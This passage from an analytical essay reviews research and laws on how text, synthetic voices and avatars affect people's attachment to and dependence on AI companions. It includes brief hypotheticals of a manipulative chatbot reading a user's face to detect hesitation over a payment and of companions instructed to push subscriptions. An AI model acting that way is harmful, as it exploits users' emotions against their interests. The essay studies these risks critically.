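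Warm versions also became less appealing with time. In the first conversation, participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four points. But separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week on average, and faster with warmer models. The published estimates imply a weekly rise of about 2.5 points with the warmest version and 1.3 with the coldest. Meanwhile, people felt less understood each week.

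People enjoyed the conversations less but minded more when they ended. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between liking and wanting, which psychologists also observe in addiction. Distress rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, which makes it a more realistic measure of separation. But it also rose among people who had talked to a cold model about policy, and some of them may simply have been sorry to lose a daily routine.

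Attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking models, not the warmest ones. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were somewhat warmer than the unadjusted Llama model.

The experiment shows that attachment can grow without a voice or a face, but with no spoken version for comparison, it doesn't show that text made people more attached. A voice might have added to the effect of warm behaviour, or it might have spoiled the personality that users had imagined.

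### Four weeks with text or a voice

OpenAI became interested in attachment because of advanced voice mode. The New York Times reports that outside testers with early access to it thanked the chatbot more often, and that some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The company then worked with the MIT Media Lab on two studies. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) say they expected live speech to encourage more emotional use than text.

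The controlled trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. Participants received special ChatGPT accounts and instructions to use them for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a text chatbot, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They instructed the neutral voice to be "formal, composed, and efficient", and the engaging one to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions. Within each group, some people received a personal question to discuss each day, some received a practical one, and some could talk about anything. This made nine conditions of about 109 people each.

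Participants completed questionnaires on four outcomes:

- loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4;
- contact with family and friends, from 0 to 5;
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5;
- problematic use, which covers signs of addiction such as loss of control, from 1 to 5.

The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week with the chatbot. Their analysis adjusts for these scores, so it would miss much of any attachment that formed in the first few days.

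The revised abstract of Fang and colleagues' paper reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions, but worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more, whichever condition they were in. Results in the March 2025 version had suggested that text creates slightly more dependence than speech. In that version, after adjustment for how long they used the chatbot, people with either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people with text. This advantage shrank with heavier use, particularly with the neutral voice.

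Even the March result would not have isolated the effect of the channel, because the text chatbot kept ChatGPT's usual personality while both voices had special instructions. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on the conversations and found more emotional cues in the text chatbot's messages than in those of either voice, even the engaging one. The text chatbot's wording may therefore have been the warmest of the three, and the experiment by Kirk and colleagues shows that warmth affects attachment.

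Some participants assigned to a voice also typed, because the researchers could not turn off text in their accounts. Participants had to have at least ten conversations in their assigned channel to count as completing the trial. Nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before the study. If many of those who disliked it dropped out, the remaining voice users would be those it suited.

### Why adjusting for time can mislead

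People in the voice groups used the chatbot for longer, averaging 5.56 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, compared with 4.35 for text. The longer use may itself be an effect of the voice, so comparing people who spent equal time may not be fair.

Suppose a voice makes a chatbot more enjoyable, so people use it more and become more dependent on it. A company deciding whether to add a voice would want to know the whole effect, including the dependence that comes from longer use. An analysis that compares only people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time leaves that part out.

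Adjusting for time can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose half the people in each group are naturally keen on chatbots, and only keenness affects dependence. The voice makes everybody talk two minutes longer but doesn't affect how dependent they become.

| Type of person | With text | With a voice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 minutes, dependence 1.2 | 6 minutes, dependence 1.2 |
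| Keen | 6 minutes, dependence 1.6 | 8 minutes, dependence 1.6 |

Average dependence is 1.4 in both the text and voice groups. But if a researcher compares only people who used the chatbot for six minutes, all the text users are keen and all the voice users are ordinary. Voice then seems to reduce dependence by 0.4 points. Random assignment had made the two groups alike, but selecting people by how long they used the chatbot made the groups different.

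The coefficients in the March version show how much adjusting for time could matter in the real trial. With time held constant, dependence was 0.074 points lower with one voice than with text and 0.114 points lower with the other, an average of 0.094. Each additional standard deviation of daily use was associated with 0.106 points more dependence. Based on the spread of the published usage figures, a standard deviation was roughly 2.6 minutes. Voice users averaged 1.51 minutes a day more than text users, or about 0.58 standard deviations, so their extra time would be associated with about 0.06 points more dependence (0.58 × 0.106).

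Including the effect of the added time leaves voice users about 0.03 points less dependent than text users, which is a third of the adjusted difference and very little on a scale from 1 to 5. The standard deviation of 2.6 minutes is a rough estimate, but two minutes would leave a difference of about 0.01 points and four minutes about 0.05. (Treating 0.106 as the effect of each extra minute, rather than of each standard deviation, would give 0.16 points for the added time and lead to the wrong conclusion that voices increased dependence overall.) The calculation also assumes that time affects dependence, which the trial did not establish.

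The researchers' method of measuring time probably exaggerated the gap between the groups. They estimated time from the interval between messages. If the next message came within a minute, they counted the interval, and otherwise they counted 15 seconds. If someone spent two minutes typing a long question, they would therefore count only 15 seconds. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can underestimate text use, since people are more likely to type a long question than to say one aloud. When a text user and a voice user had the same recorded time, the text user had probably spent longer with the chatbot.

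The statistical significance of the March results is also open to doubt. The regression lists 4,896 degrees of freedom, which should be slightly below the number of independent observations. The trial had 981 people, and five rows of data for each would make 4,905. The analysis seems to have treated several records from the same person as if they came from different people. In the worst case, the margins of error would be less than half as large as they should be, and a reported p-value of 0.001 should have been about 0.14. A separate week-by-week model in the same version showed no significant effect of voice.

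The trial provides no good evidence that either text or voice makes people more dependent than the other over four weeks of light use. There could still be a modest difference in either direction, especially since the chatbot's personality varied along with the channel.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

Phang and colleagues ran 25 automated classifiers on 398,707 conversations that ordinary ChatGPT users had in October and November 2024. Each classifier checked for a cue, such as a user seeking support or a chatbot using a pet name. Most flagged their cue between three and ten times as often in voice conversations as in text, which seems at first to show that speech is far more emotional.

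Those users had chosen their own channel, and someone who wants comfort may be more likely to choose voice than someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. In the trial, where the researchers assigned the channel, voice users did not clearly show more emotional cues than text users. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, text users showed more emotional cues when averaged across messages. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

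The classifiers found slightly fewer emotional conversations in advanced voice mode than in standard voice mode, which also counts against the idea that realistic speech makes people emotional. Standard mode turned the user's speech into text, got a written reply and read it aloud, while advanced mode processed speech directly and was more realistic. Advanced mode was new at the time, so users may not have got used to it yet.

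To study heavy use, OpenAI followed people who had been among the 1,000 most active users of advanced voice mode on at least one day. About 6,000 of them held most of their conversations in English. Most rarely or never triggered a given classifier for emotional cues, but for a small number, such cues appeared in more than half of their conversations, a pattern that an average over all users would hide.

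OpenAI also surveyed heavy users and a random sample of other voice users, and received 4,076 responses. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Those who did were more likely to express affection and seek support in their conversations.

Among heavy users active on at least 14 days, emotional cues mostly stayed level or became less common over time, though a few people showed a steady increase. But OpenAI began following these users only after they had become heavy users, so any earlier growth in attachment would not appear in the data. The study also covered only their spoken conversations, so it can't show whether an equally devoted group of text users existed.

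In the trial, an engaging voice may have changed how people used the chatbot. Among participants who could talk about anything, those with the engaging voice were more likely to make small talk and less likely to ask factual questions than those in the other groups. They also made up the largest share of the heaviest tenth of users. The researchers assigned the voices at random, so participants' own taste for voice can't easily explain these differences. More casual conversation and longer use could lead to attachment in a few people even if the average barely changed.

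### Whether heavy use causes dependence

In the trial, the people who used the chatbot most became more dependent on it and spent less time with others. The researchers randomly assigned the channel and the topic, but not how long people used the chatbot, so this result doesn't show that longer use makes people dependent.

Attachment to the chatbot may have led people to use it more, or something else could have caused both the attachment and the heavier use. Someone whose partner moved out during the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more, seen fewer friends and felt more dependent, even if the chatbot had no effect.

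Some evidence suggests that the heaviest users differed from the start. People who had less contact with family and friends before the study tended to use the chatbot more, although the correlation was only −0.09. Longer use was associated with a larger decline in social contact, with a correlation of −0.217. The first correlation is too weak to explain the second by itself, but heavy users might also have differed in other ways.

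Adjusting for people's starting scores does not fully solve this problem. A short questionnaire measures loneliness or dependence imperfectly, so two people with the same score may still differ in how much they need company. The adjustment also can't account for anything that happens after the study begins. The starting score for dependence came after a week of use, by which time heavy users might already have formed a bond.

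Phang and colleagues give another example of how these figures can mislead. People with little social contact at the start tended to gain some, and people with a lot tended to lose some. This seems to conflict with the finding that less sociable people used the chatbot more and that heavy users became less sociable. The pattern may only reflect regression to the mean, since people who have an unusually quiet month before a study will usually have a more typical one next, however much they use a chatbot.

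A stronger test would randomly assign how long people use a chatbot, with some limited to five minutes a day and others asked to spend an hour. Participants in the existing trial averaged only 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. By comparison, Judy chatted with her scammer for about two hours every night.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that contact with AI can make people want more of it. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to share it with a human or an AI. In two of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute typed conversation, so some people got the partner they wanted and others didn't. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

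Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive support from an AI or a human, regardless of which they had chosen. People who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a human's, but people who had chosen a human did not. Studies of voluntary chatbot users may therefore overstate how satisfying other people would find chatbots. Talking to an AI also made people more willing to choose one next time, whichever partner they had first chosen. Because assignment was random, this can't be explained by keen users seeking out the AI.

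Shi and colleagues also analysed the 981-person trial and found that only participants who had personal conversations with the chatbot came to prefer AI more and humans less for discussing personal matters over the 28 days. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that emotional topics increased reliance on the AI by 8.61 points compared with political ones, about three times the effect of a warmer model. The gap grew from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth.

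The March analysis of the trial seems to contradict this, because personal conversations were associated with less dependence than open-ended ones. However, people in the open-ended group could also discuss personal matters, so they were a poor comparison group. The questionnaires also measured different things. For example, a man might decide he would rather tell a chatbot than his brother about his divorce, but not feel upset on days when he doesn't use it.

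## What this means for products with voices and avatars

A chatbot with a voice or an avatar gives its user some of the cues that text leaves out. If people idealise a typed partner because those cues are missing, adding them should make their impressions more realistic, and with a human partner it often does. It may not with an AI product, because the company that shapes the words also chooses the voice and the face.

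The table sets out what adding a voice or face probably does to each mechanism. Much of the right-hand column is inference, because most experiments with AI change several mechanisms at once.

| Mechanism | A human partner adds a real voice or face | An AI product adds a synthetic voice or avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Idealisation | Weaker, because real cues can contradict the imagined person | Partly replaced, because appealing cues fill the gaps |
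| Editing | Weaker, because people can't revise live speech | Unchanged, because software composes the voice and expression too |
| Self-disclosure | Mixed, because people say more but ask fewer personal questions | Probably unchanged or greater, if users don't feel judged |
| Hidden identity | Weaker, unless the person uses cloning software | Replaced by an invented identity |
| Throughput | Greater, because people speak faster than they type | Lower if speech replaces text, unchanged if the text stays on screen |

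### When people finally see each other

In 2001, Walther, Celeste Slovacek and Lisa Tidwell compared new online groups with groups that had worked together for some time. Some members saw photographs of their partners. The photographs increased affection in the new groups but reduced it in the established ones. According to *Accept no substitutes*, a blogger's report of a talk by Walther, even neutral cues had a negative effect.

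The hyperpersonal model can explain both results. Members of a new group haven't imagined much about each other yet, so an ordinary photograph makes a stranger seem more real. Members of an established group have had time to imagine someone appealing, and most photographs show someone more ordinary. People don't seem to anticipate this problem. Walther (2012), in *Visual cues in computer-mediated communication*, notes that people say they prefer several channels, although visual cues often don't improve the work of online groups.

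Meeting in person can have a similar effect. Ramirez and Zhang (2007), in *When Online Meets Offline*, compared partners who stayed online with partners who met after a short or long period of typing to each other. Those who stayed online reported the most intimacy and social attraction. Meeting early modestly improved relationships, and meeting late harmed them by a larger amount. Ramirez and Wang (2008), in a paper with the same main title, examined how people reacted to what they learned when they met. People who met after a short acquaintance online found the new information reassuring. Those who met after a long acquaintance judged the information more negatively and felt less certain about their partner than people who had stayed online.

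The pattern also appears in online dating. *When online dating partners meet offline* (Ramirez, Sumner and colleagues, 2015) found a curved relationship between how much couples had communicated online and how their first meeting went, including how intimate it seemed and whether they expected the relationship to last. Some contact beforehand seems to help, but too much seems to hurt. Sumner, Ramirez and Herrera attribute the harm to the unrealistically positive impressions people form when they spend a long time exchanging text they can edit.

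The dating study is weaker evidence than the comparisons of groups and partners, because daters choose when to meet. Someone who has doubts about a match, or something to hide, may put off the first date for weeks, and that date might have gone badly even if it had happened earlier. But in all of these studies, real cues were more likely to disappoint people who had been writing to each other for a long time. If Hannah wants to know what Colin is like, she should ask to meet him in the first month rather than the tenth.

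### Why a synthetic voice may not disappoint

Colin's voice can disappoint Hannah because he didn't choose it. It may sound impatient on a day when his messages are gentle, and he can do little about that. A company can record twenty synthetic voices, ask users to rate them and release only the favourite, so most users never hear the ones that might have disappointed them. It can also let each user choose a voice, which makes a mismatch even less likely.

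The same applies to faces. In *TANDE*, Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026) built an avatar for emotional conversations in which a language model specifies the words, facial expression and animation for each reply. A person's face can fall halfway through a kind sentence and reveal something the speaker didn't mean to show. This avatar's expression is part of the message, like an emoji. The software may select an expression that looks wrong, but the expression can't reveal a hidden mood.

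When designers give a product a face, they still make choices that users might have preferred to make themselves. Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026), in *If I Can See You*, studied 17 people who already had close relationships with AI companions. Twelve described the relationship as a friendship and five as a romance. For three weeks, the participants kept a diary with photographs of everyday places where they might want their companion. The researchers then interviewed them about images that showed a companion in those places, as it might appear through mixed-reality glasses.

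Several participants saw drawbacks to giving a companion a body. One man said that its "concreteness can also limit my imagination", because with a voice alone he could invent the companion's looks and personality. Another feared that too much embodiment would break the fantasy. A third said that an avatar might only make a few movements, such as waving or spinning, while a voice let him imagine the whole scene.

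These comments support the idea that idealisation is easier with fewer cues. However, the man who worried about his imagination also said that a body would make the companion feel more real. Users may therefore exchange a partner they have partly invented for one that feels more present, and the interviews can't show which produces the stronger attachment. Nobody in the study had used the glasses, so participants were guessing how they would feel. They also came from Reddit forums for people who already liked AI companions.

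A fixed voice or face also gives users something new to lose. Some participants wanted their companion to age with them, but others wanted it never to change. One said that ageing might "reduce what I love about the AI before". The company decides whether the companion changes. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes research on two product changes, the removal of erotic role-play from the companion app Replika and the release of OpenAI's GPT-5. After both, users reacted more negatively, wrote more about loss and increasingly demanded the old version back. Neither change concerned a voice or an avatar, but a company that withdrew a favourite voice could expect similar complaints.

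### What a voice or body changes about confiding

Chen and colleagues' participants mostly expected to confide more in a companion with a body. One thought that seeing and hearing it would make him reveal some of his secrets, and another said that people would rather share things with a real friend than with "a voice on your phone". This conflicts with the older experiment by Sproull and colleagues, in which people presented themselves more favourably to a talking face than to text. Familiarity may explain the difference, since people may be on their best behaviour with an unfamiliar face and relax with one they know. However, a remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than an experiment.

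One participant considered lost privacy a more serious risk than emotional dependence. Feelings might fade, he said, but someone could use disclosed information for blackmail years later. A companion that other people can see and talk to adds another risk, because visitors could question it. One man was happy for his companion to tell people whether he was at home, but not to answer anything more complicated.

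People can use text almost anywhere, an advantage the hyperpersonal model doesn't mention. One woman said she would send her companion messages from the bath but would never want its body in the room. Other participants wanted the avatar to disappear or become a voice while they were cooking, and several worried about strangers seeing them talk to it. People can type to a companion during a meeting, on a bus or while lying awake beside a partner. If attachment grows with frequent contact, being able to use a companion in all these places could matter more than how lifelike it is during any one conversation.

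Spoken and visual products can also collect cues from the user. The TANDE system used a webcam to check users' expressions about five times a second, sorted them into eight categories such as sadness and fear, and gave the result to the language model. It did the analysis on the user's computer and sent no video to a server, but another product could send it. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that AI can also look for emotion in someone's voice, the way they walk or the wording of a message.

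Video with an avatar is quite unlike video with a person. When Hannah and Colin talk on camera, each may catch the other in an unguarded moment. With an avatar, Hannah sees a designed face, while her camera shows the software her real one. Emotion recognition makes mistakes, but a supportive chatbot can use it to comfort people. A manipulative chatbot could use it to detect when she hesitates over a payment, which would be harder to tell from her typing.

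### Identity and length

A human partner can use text to hide their age or accent. An AI companion has neither, so giving it a voice creates an identity for it. A user who knows the companion is software may still respond to it as a calm woman of forty or a cheerful young man. This can also work against the company, as it did when a female AI voice became less persuasive when it argued against stereotypes about women.

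A voice clearly weakens only one mechanism, throughput, and only when speech replaces text. Many voice products also show a transcript, and an avatar could display a page of statistics while it speaks. Such a product would keep the volume of text and gain whatever a voice adds.

A spoken conversation also doesn't impose all the limits that removed the AI's lead over champion debaters, because a speaking AI can reply at once instead of waiting a minute and a half. It would make fewer claims than an AI writing without limits, but probably more than the limited AI in the same amount of time.

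### Does a more lifelike agent build a closer relationship?

Experiments from 2026 suggest that making an agent more lifelike doesn't reliably make people like it more. Gedeus and colleagues tested the small signals that show someone is listening. Thirty-six people aged 18 to 25 each had three conversations with the TANDE avatar, lasting five to eight minutes, about difficult experiences in their past, the previous week and their near future. In one conversation the avatar stood idle while they talked, in another it nodded, and in the third it nodded and said "mhm".

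The three versions did not differ significantly in rapport (p = 0.559), perceived empathy (p = 0.489) or engagement (p = 0.264). The still avatar had slightly higher averages for rapport and engagement. Fourteen people preferred nodding, 12 preferred the still avatar and eight preferred the version with both signals, while two noticed no difference. Because everyone tried all three versions, the study could detect smaller differences than if it had assigned 12 people to each.

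However, the avatar's timing was poor. It said "mhm" about every seven seconds while someone was speaking, whatever they were saying, and one participant felt "constantly getting cut off". Better timing might have helped. Gedeus and colleagues also suggest that the sympathetic wording, which was the same in all three versions, mattered more than the signals. All three versions also had a voice and a face, so the study can't show whether people would have felt closer to the avatar than to a text chatbot.

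Cheng, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, gave an agent a body that people could hear but not see. Twenty-four people had three-minute conversations with four versions of it. The versions differed in whether the voice seemed to come from a particular place in the room and whether people heard the agent doing things, such as typing on a laptop or picking up toy blocks. Both additions strengthened the feeling of sharing a room with someone. But the sounds of activity made the agent seem less attentive, made its messages harder to follow and left a worse impression. Feeling an agent's presence and feeling close to it are therefore separate outcomes, and a company could increase the first while reducing the second.

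Deskmate, a tool that Hamada and Gu released in November 2026, could help researchers separate the effect of a face from that of a voice. It uses the audio that a commercial voice service plays in a browser tab to move an avatar's mouth in time with the speech. Researchers can randomly assign people to see no avatar, a still one or a moving one, without changing the service's voice or software. Deskmate has worked with ChatGPT and Grok. Participants need no special equipment, so a study could follow many of them at home for weeks.

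Deskmate lets the conversation vary. If a moving face makes people talk more about their feelings, the AI's replies will change too, and the experiment will measure the combined effect of the face and the changed replies. Hamada and Gu point out that playing the same recorded speech to everyone would isolate the effect of the face. A company would care more about the combined effect. The tool can't compare either version with text, and Hamada and Gu have not yet tested whether the avatar changes anything.

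### What companies have said

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety document from August 2024, warned that a human-like voice might lead people to trust false answers, and that users might need less contact with other people. OpenAI said it would study emotional reliance further, including how speech contributes to it. The four-week trial that followed provided no good evidence that voice made people more dependent than text did.

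Other companies sell embodiment as an attraction. Hamada and Gu note that xAI began offering animated 3D companions to paying Grok subscribers in July 2025, and that the electronics company Razer announced a hologram companion for the desk in January 2026. In 2025, Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters but still let them make videos and stories with the characters. The company evidently saw the main risk in the conversation rather than the animated character. The experiment in which a warmer text model increased separation distress supports that judgement, at least for adults.

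### Safeguards in text and in speech

Telling people that they are talking to an AI is the most common safeguard. In a typed chat, a label can stay at the top of the screen, though users may stop noticing it. A spoken reminder lasts only seconds, but listeners can't scroll past it. A written label is useless to someone who talks to an AI companion through earphones with their phone in a pocket.

Designers also have to choose which voice gives a spoken reminder. If the companion gives it in its own voice, it could say something like "I'm only an AI, but I'm always here for you", which might strengthen the bond. A separate, neutral voice would avoid this, as would a sound effect followed by a fixed sentence that the language model can't rephrase.

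In either form, a reminder does little beyond correcting the belief that the AI is human. Participants in the four-week trials knew that they were using a chatbot, and some still became attached. Gale Lucas's experiment with the virtual interviewer suggests that a reminder might even make people confide more, because participants were more open when they believed no human was involved. Users also don't learn from the reminder whose interests the AI serves. They may know that a companion is software but not that the company has instructed it to recommend a subscription.

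Reminders to take a break usually appear after two or three hours of continuous use, and few people would see one. Of the 17 committed companion users in Chen and colleagues' study, 14 reported two hours or less of use a day in total. Even Judy's nightly chats with her scammer lasted only about two hours, and an AI can change someone's opinion in minutes. A limit on total daily or weekly use would reach more of the people at risk, although researchers don't know whether heavy use causes dependence or results from it.

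Limiting message length applies mainly to text and has better evidence, because AI was less persuasive when it had to write at human length and speed. Limiting length without speed might achieve less, and it would make a chatbot worse at explaining a contract or a diagnosis. A company could apply the limit only when the AI argues for a contested view, but it would need a reliable way to recognise those conversations. Shorter messages might not help much with requests to sign or donate, because the number of facts seemed less important there.

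Age limits protect children in every channel if the company knows which users are children. A typed conversation gives few clues about age. A voice or a camera image gives more, but using them means collecting sensitive data about everyone. Age limits for children also don't protect people over 60, who lose the most money to romance fraud.

The remaining safeguard, a voice or video call to check who someone is, applies to human partners. An early call is still worthwhile because it corrects flattering guesses about an honest partner before they build up. But a call no longer proves who someone is. A stronger check is to reach the person through contact details they didn't supply. If Colin says he teaches at a particular school, Hannah can find the school's number herself and ask for him.

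### Whether the law treats text, voice and avatars alike

The main laws on AI companions mostly apply to every channel, though some details differ by channel. This fits the evidence, which gives no strong reason to regulate text more strictly than speech or the reverse.

| Law | What users must learn | Reminders during use | Where the channel matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 as signed in 2025 | That the companion is AI, if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors in every case | Every three hours for known minors, with advice to take a break | Exempts some stand-alone voice assistants |
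| New York, section 1702 | That they are not communicating with a human | Every three hours for everyone | Notice may be spoken or written |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious | None | Extra duties for emotion recognition and deepfakes |
| China, draft rules of December 2025 | That they are interacting with AI | After two hours of continuous use | Names text, images, audio and video together |

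California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system with a "natural language interface" that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. Typed, spoken and animated companions can all meet that definition. The law exempts a stand-alone voice-assistant speaker, but only if it doesn't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response. A speaker that only sets timers is therefore exempt, but one that asks how someone's date went probably isn't. The law took effect in January 2026, and annual reports on suicide prevention are due from July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on companion chatbots SB 243 enters into force with grace period*.

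One of its rules for minors shows how a law can leave a channel uncovered. The 2025 text required operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit "visual material" or directly telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. That wording covers an avatar's appearance, but it would seem not to cover a voice that describes an explicit scene without telling the child to do anything.

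California amended that part of the law in September 2026 through SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the amendment limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the amendment. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. A time limit is stricter than a reminder because a child can't dismiss it and keep chatting.

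New York's rule is the clearest about speech. New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice, "either verbally or in writing", at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The opening notice is not required more than once a day. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) lists an effective date of November 5, 2025, and Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day.

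An earlier New York State Senate bill would have prescribed the notice's exact words, including that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", and required written notices to be in bold capitals of at least 16 points. The enacted version leaves the wording and format to the company. It doesn't expressly require the notice to match the channel, so whether a line of text is enough during a spoken conversation depends on what counts as conspicuous. It also doesn't prevent the companion from delivering the notice affectionately.

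The EU's AI Act, which set August 2026 as the general starting date for its transparency duties, draws the sharpest distinctions between channels. Its basic duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI applies to any system designed to interact with them. A separate duty covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data. A companion would therefore have to tell users if it judged their mood from their face or tone of voice, but not if it did so from their typed words. The Act's definition of a deepfake likewise covers images, audio and video that resemble real people or events, but not text. A company that gave an avatar a real actor's face would have to disclose that the face was artificial, but that rule would not require disclosure for imitating the actor's writing style.

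The draft from China's Cyberspace Administration covers services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. It suggests using pop-up windows for the two-hour reminder, which work better on a screen than in audio. Besides this time-based reminder, companies would have to watch for signs of excessive dependence and remind those users that they are talking to an AI.

The EU Act also prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies equally to typed messages and to an avatar's facial expressions. It may be hardest to enforce against long, mostly accurate lists of facts, which worked best in the persuasion experiments.
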